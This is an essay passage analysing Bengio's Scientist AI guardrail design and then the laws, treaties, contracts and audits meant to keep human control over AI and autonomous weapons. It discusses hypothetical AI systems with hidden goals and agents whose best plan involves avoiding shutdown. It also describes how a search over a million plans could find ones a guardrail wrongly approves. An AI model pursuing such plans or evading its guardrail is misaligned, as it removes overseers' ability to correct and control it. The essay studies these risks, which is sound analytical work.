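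The proof is short because if at most a certain share of the Predictors in each group are dangerous, then at most that share of all Predictors are dangerous. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder, and nobody can calculate either for a real system.

The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, where the harm to each depends on 100 replies. A guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

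But a neural network's errors are often related. A Predictor that underestimates the danger of flattery might approve all 10,000 replies because of that one flaw, and the flaw might not be rare. Bengio and colleagues say their figure is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the training score.

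The case for a small *C* is that nothing in the training points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Researchers could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

The argument also assumes that nobody chose the data or the initial estimates to steer the result, and that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. The second assumption matters because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by the harm that would actually occur. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor that ignores it still counts as safe.

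Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers:

- misuse by people who deliberately put an honest Predictor to harmful ends
- honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power
- agents that developers build on top of the Predictor
- trick queries, and interactions between several Predictors

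### Has anyone tested the assumptions?

Nobody has yet tested them on a trained Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* proposed experiments but reported no results, and in November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction. LawZero's listed research includes an experiment on whether ordinary language models detect disturbances to their internal activity, but no trained Predictor.

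Bengio plans two kinds of test. LawZero could train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It could also retrain existing models on the new kind of data and see whether they become more honest without becoming less capable. The second approach is cheaper, but the theorem wouldn't apply to the retrained models.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) examined whether ordinary language models learn what is true or only what sounds true. The researchers showed models obvious cases, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, then tested them on surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. With more training, the models didn't steadily improve but switched back and forth between following the truth and following what sounded true.

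These models had learned from ordinary text, without labels separating claims from facts, so the result doesn't count against Scientist AI. But Bengio and colleagues assume that their Predictor will learn to use "x is true" to mean that x really is true, even on subjects where it has seen only people's claims. If it instead learned to estimate what sounds true, its answers could be systematically wrong without any hidden goal.

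### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even a Predictor trained this way could cause a bank run by forecasting that a bank will fail. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the AI could make its forecasts as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. But people consult forecasts to decide what to do, and a forecast that ignores its own influence may be wrong once people read it and act on it.

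The 2026 design instead has the Predictor estimate what would happen after each possible forecast. Suppose depositors panic if the published chance of a bank failing is 30% or more, giving it a 90% chance of failing, compared with 5% otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate. The scaffold has to choose between them by a rule that people have written down and can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm, which here would be 5%.

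Sometimes no forecast is accurate, because people change their behavior in response to it. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, the real chance might be 10% after such a warning and 80% without one. The scaffold could minimize the error by publishing a number just under 50%, but drivers who trusted it would hit jams far more often than they expected.

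This answers the worry that the Predictor might secretly choose the outcome, because people can read the rule that decides it. But whoever writes the rule then has a lot of power. Saving a bank is easy to defend, but no neutral rule can choose between two election candidates if either would win once the system predicted it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested withholding such forecasts.

### A loop that turns the Predictor into an agent

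As with an ordinary language model, a simple program could turn the Predictor into part of an agent. The program could list a thousand things a company might do, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to raise profits, carry out the one with the highest estimate and repeat.

Bengio now intends to build such agents. He told 80,000 Hours that there is demand for them, and that the next step after the guardrail is an agent with similar guarantees. The Predictor would estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. It also recommends adding other, partly independent checks.

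A search for effective plans can also find dangerous ones that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. Someone who proposes a single dangerous plan will almost certainly fail, but a program that tries a million will find about 100 that pass. Bengio accepts that no guardrail can withstand an opponent that is free to search for its weaknesses. He proposes training the planner and the guardrail together in one network, so that the planner doesn't learn to exploit cases where the guardrail is unreliable. The guardrail would also reject plans when its estimate is too uncertain.

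This may work, but the published theorem doesn't cover it. The remaining advantage is that the agent's goal is written in code people can read. A readable goal can still be unsafe, because the best plan for reaching it may involve avoiding shutdown. The guardrail would then have to recognise the plan as an attempt to escape human control.

An agent could also form inside the Predictor even though nothing rewarded it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an agent would either show up in the Explainer's written reasons or have to make the coordinated errors that training penalises. They accept that the network might contain knowledge it can't express in words. This is part of the unsolved problem of getting a model to report its internal knowledge accurately, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

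### Would it arrive in time?

Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because it could use the same kinds of network and the same text in a different format. A company that used it only to monitor an existing agent might have to train two large models, which would roughly double its computing costs. But LawZero can't afford a model on this scale. It had raised about $35 million from donors by April 2026, and *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026) put the cost of competing with the leading models in the billions. LawZero hopes that a small version will persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one.

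Bengio also thinks the design might be more capable than current models, because it has to reason in steps it can check. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio replied that they are too absorbed in short-term competition to try a different approach. Without a trained system, there is little evidence for either view.

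An AI without agency may also be at a disadvantage because, as Gwern argued, agents can learn by acting. Bengio replies that a good predictor can estimate how much each experiment would teach it, and people or a supervised agent could then run the most useful ones. The predictor could also learn from records of what other agents did. These methods would provide some of the benefit of acting, but the system would probably learn more slowly than if it could act for itself.

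A Predictor might lose to an agent even if it knew just as much. In the comments on the interview, a reader called Linch compared an army whose AI tells soldiers where to aim with one whose AI aims and fires. The second army has a clear advantage, and a business run entirely by agents might have a similar advantage over one that only takes advice from AI. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, added that many developers wouldn't ask the Predictor whether their plans were safe. Others would ask, be told that disaster was likely, and go ahead for fear that someone more reckless would get there first.

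Bengio argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches, and he doesn't claim that this one is sure to succeed in time. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't resolve the objections from Linch and Dickens. Companies already have strong economic reasons to prefer agents, and a safer alternative would displace agents only if it were competitive or if governments restricted them. Bengio himself wants international agreements as well as better technology.

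### Which risks would remain?

| Danger | What the design would change |
|---|---|
| An AI has hidden goals and resists correction | Very unlikely for the Predictor itself, if the assumptions hold |
| Other developers' agents have such goals | Less dangerous if the Predictor checks their actions, otherwise unchanged |
| A person uses AI to do harm or seize power | Harder while the guardrail is on, but its owner can remove it |
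| An honest error affects many decisions | Less likely if the Predictor reports its uncertainty well, but still possible |
| People become unable to decide without AI | Not prevented, and perhaps more likely because the AI deserves more trust |

Bengio now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to take power than people are to lose control of AI by accident, partly because he thinks he has found a way to prevent such an accident. The group could use an honest Predictor to find its opponents and plan against them.

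The last danger can arise without bad intentions. Suppose a health ministry asks the Predictor how many deaths to expect under each of several budgets. At first the ministry's analysts make their own forecasts too, but the Predictor's are consistently better, so ministers start choosing whichever budget has the fewest predicted deaths. Ten years later the analysts have left, and nobody in the ministry can draw up a budget without the Predictor.

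The guardrail might never block an answer, even when the combined effect of the answers is large. Suppose each answer adds 0.001 to the logarithm of the odds that the ministry loses the ability to decide for itself. This is far below the threshold of 0.1, so the scaffold releases every answer. If the effects simply add up, 5,000 answers add 5, which would raise a 1% chance to about 60%.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable answers can add up to a larger effect. They say designers must check the whole series of answers as well as each one, perhaps by setting a total risk budget. With a budget of 0.5, the ministry would get 500 answers before the Predictor had to stop. But this works only if the designers thought to count dependence as a harm, and a ministry that found the answers useful would want a bigger budget.

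The guardrail also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. That is true while the ministry has its own analysts, but once they are gone, a missing answer could leave hospitals without money. Because the guardrail weighs the risk of giving an answer against the risk of withholding it, it would then approve more answers, and the ministry would become even more dependent on the AI. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

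An honest Predictor would still help officials. If it reported 55% for one forecast and 95% for another, they would know where to look more closely, and they could ask it how dependent on it they had become. If it remained an adviser, people would still have to carry out its advice, so they would keep some of the bargaining power they would lose to agents.

The Predictor also can't settle what the ministry should value. Its design treats a statement such as "torture is wrong" as something a person said, and doesn't guarantee that it will find the moral truth. That leaves ministers to decide how to weigh cancer treatment against mental health care. They could avoid this decision by asking the Predictor which budget most voters would approve of, or which one the minister would choose after a month's thought. Those are factual questions, and an honest Predictor might answer them well. If ministers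 always adopted the answer, they would no longer be deciding what the health service is for, even though the Predictor had no preference about it.

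## Can law limit what is handed to machines?

A ministry that always follows an honest AI's advice breaks no rule unless a law requires it to make some decisions itself. Laws can also help those who want to keep control but can't afford to do so alone, such as the two firms that dropped their human reviewers.

But even if a law made both firms keep their reviewers, each could still save $0.60 per update by secretly breaking it, or $600,000 over a million updates. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than $6 million to make cheating unprofitable. In general, a penalty deters only if

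gain from breaking the rule < chance of detection × penalty

States are the hardest to deter, because no court can reliably punish a great power and cheating might help a state survive a war.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate agreements called protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, its 128 member states had to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons.

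Most of the states wanted binding rules on AI weapons. By a campaign group's count, cited by the legal news site JURIST, 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort and had called for a draft protocol within a year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

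The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), who clearly favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text changed over the last two nights. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the delegates discussed a "framework protocol", although hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. Supporters of a treaty then made one concession after another, accepting first an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and later one without that presumption.

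At about 2 am on Saturday, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The new wording commits states to much less. Governments that elaborate an instrument, rather than negotiate prohibitions, could end up with a list of good practices without having to argue about which weapons to prohibit. A group of experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. That decision also needs consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it after two years of work.

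The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry saw it as evidence that progress is still possible despite geopolitical tensions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

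The Swiss have a point, because all the main military powers took part, and a text they accept could restrain more weapons than one they ignore. However, growing support has not yet produced stronger texts. In September a record number of states backed negotiations, but the experts' final report was "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

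Supporters could try to avoid the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign group, points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members, 65 or more, can call a negotiating conference open to all states. In principle, the 98 are more than enough. They could also write a separate treaty, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five European members that border Russia announced that they would leave it because they felt threatened and wanted mines for defence. They decided to leave even though a ban on mines is much easier to check than a ban on autonomy would be.

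### Which machines would a treaty cover?

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A Patriot battery seems to fit this definition even when its crew approves every shot, because it can fire without them. A treaty that banned everything fitting the definition would therefore also ban missile defences that many governments consider essential.

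The ICRC's narrower proposal (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge, by contrast, becomes a military target only because of how an army uses it, which is harder for a machine to judge.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover software that only recommends targets, because that software doesn't attack anything. Such a treaty might therefore have done nothing to prevent the attack on the school in Minab, where Maven recommended the target and people reportedly approved it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole process, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The treaty would then cover software that recommends targets, but it would also cover much more of an army's other software, and states would probably resist it more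 strongly.

### The American directive

The United States has had its own rule on autonomous weapons since 2012. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense must design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (May 2026) still described this version as American policy. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, so newer wording may have replaced it.

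The 2023 directive requires realistic testing and legal reviews, but War on the Rocks points out that it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the mission. A system that defends a ship against drones may need less human input than a munition that circles over a city looking for a target. People can also exercise judgment before launch, when they set the weapon's limits.

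Requiring human control is stricter than requiring human judgement, because an officer can decide carefully and in good faith to launch a weapon, then have no way to call it back. This difference helps explain why American diplomats rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines and systems that are not weapons, so it apparently doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. The laws of war still apply to people who use mines or such software.

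The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but not a statute, which only Congress can change. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee endorsed a draft defence law in June that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also make it official policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight. It would therefore encourage delegation while leaving the Pentagon to decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

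### A promise about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't a treaty. It doesn't define control or provide for inspections, and it doesn't prevent either country from using AI to detect an attack or advise its leaders.

The promise may hold anyway, because neither government has much to gain by breaking it. A country that let a machine launch its missiles would risk its own destruction if the machine acted on a false alarm. The main exception is a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders and wants to be sure of retaliating. Secure communications and missiles on hidden submarines reduce that fear, so they may do more than inspections would to keep people in charge.

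### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also try to limit its use by contract. In early 2026 Anthropic sought to restrict the Pentagon's use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Lieber Institute reports that the Pentagon insisted instead on "any lawful use".

The two positions on autonomous weapons differed widely because American policy doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. A contract that allows any lawful use adds no restrictions to the existing rules, some of which the Pentagon writes itself. OpenAI then reached an agreement that referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Such a clause limits the Pentagon only if the contract specifies which version of the policy applies, or if the policy stays the same.

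A good argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. But a government that rejects a supplier's limits for this reason should be willing to let its legislature set some. The dispute also showed how little a single supplier can do, since the Pentagon eventually replaced Claude. A supplier can enforce its limits only to the extent that the customer needs it, unless its competitors insist on the same terms.

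### What does the EU require of overseers?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act doesn't apply to military systems.

Under Article 14, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The organisation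 that uses a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, it is too early to judge the article by its results.

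Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the EU AI Act gives the duty to address automation bias to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. The provider has to make it possible for users to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. A provider can display a clear warning about over-reliance, but it can't stop a hospital from giving its doctors 72 seconds per case.

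They also think a regulator would struggle to prove that the bias had occurred, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have decided. A high approval rate wouldn't prove it either, since the system may be accurate.

A regulator could test an official who reviews AI recommendations on asylum claims by mixing in 50 that it knows are wrong. If the official approves 45 of them, the oversight isn't working. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require such a test, but the technical standards that accompany the Act could. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias and to hold both providers and users accountable.

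Article 14 might not cover a European system like Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to include systems that only follow rules written by people. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law could still apply, since it restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not AI is involved. But because of the word "solely", an organisation has a reason to add a human approver, even one who has no time to consider each decision.

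### Why is human control hard to verify?

| Rule | Who can check compliance | What breaking it gains |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty restricting autonomous weapons | Other states, mostly from outside | Faster attacks, and drones that work when jammed |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon and Congress | Speed, and fewer operators |
| The nuclear statement | Nobody outside each government | Little, unless leaders fear a surprise attack |
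| A supplier's contract | The supplier, if it can see how the customer uses its model | Uses that the supplier forbids |
| Article 14 | Regulators with legal powers to inspect | The cost of reviewers' time |

Nuclear treaties have relied on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. The missiles had different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from each missile.

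No such device can detect human approval. A Patriot crew can approve every shot while inspectors watch and switch to automatic mode after they leave. Inspecting the software wouldn't show which mode the crew will use, because the system is meant to have both. Inspectors who examined the weapon's records after a battle might learn whether someone pressed a button before each shot. But armies keep such records secret and could falsify them, and a record of a button press doesn't show whether the person had time to think.

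Some limits would be easier to check. If a drone has no radio or cable, no one can approve its actions after launch. Other states can often see where a ship or missile battery is, so they could check compliance with a rule that keeps automated weapons away from a border. These rules limit what a weapon can do without good judgment, but they don't guarantee that judgment.

A country's own parliament, courts and auditors can check much more than a foreign inspector can. If an army attacks 1,000 targets a day and employs ten people to approve them, each working ten hours, they have at most six minutes per target. An auditor could work this out from staff rosters without seeing any secret software. A legislature could therefore set a minimum time for each decision, or require a separate team to check a random sample.

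Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal arms control on military AI, partly because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They recommend starting with confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information to reduce mistrust without agreeing to give anything up. For instance, two countries could tell each other which air defences might fire automatically. Neither could be sure the other was telling the truth, but a warning might prevent an accident that both want to avoid.

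### Is existing law enough?

The United States argues that the laws of war already require human judgment where it matters most. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would harm civilians excessively, and take precautions. They have these duties whatever weapon they use, and they remain responsible for the result. On this view, a single standard of control couldn't suit both a ship's defences and a drone over a city, and talking about control of the machine may distract from the responsibility of the person who used it.

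Minab partly supports this argument. UN investigators were able to conclude under existing law that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify its target, but they did so six months after the attack. Existing law imposes only a general duty on commanders to check targets and doesn't specify how many people should do it or how long they should have. More specific rules could make it harder to cut those checks before a war. The *Lieber Institute* article, though otherwise sympathetic to the American position, accepts that a flexible standard can quickly become a formality when operators face too many targets. It recommends minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for the riskiest functions.

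American officials have also argued that governments should agree on how existing law applies before they write new rules. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating a treaty despite such fundamental disagreements "is likely to fail". The expert group has since spent three years on the subject and provisionally agreed on a definition, but the United States still opposed a mandate for a binding treaty. This raises the question of how much more agreement the United States would need.

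The other main objection is that rivals will cheat. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, especially where jamming cuts the connection between a weapon and its operator. This is a strong objection to requiring approval for every shot, but a weaker one to banning autonomous weapons that target people, because an army could keep automatic defences against missiles and drones. Such a ban might also benefit armies. The ICRC warns that armed groups could acquire or modify these weapons, and an army that helps make them common may later have to face them.

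A rule can also be worth keeping even when a rival breaks it. An army that checks its targets more carefully kills fewer civilians and wastes fewer missiles, even if its enemy does not. But if the extra checks would give the enemy time to destroy its forces first, the army will probably keep the rule only if it believes the enemy does too, and it has no reliable way to find out.
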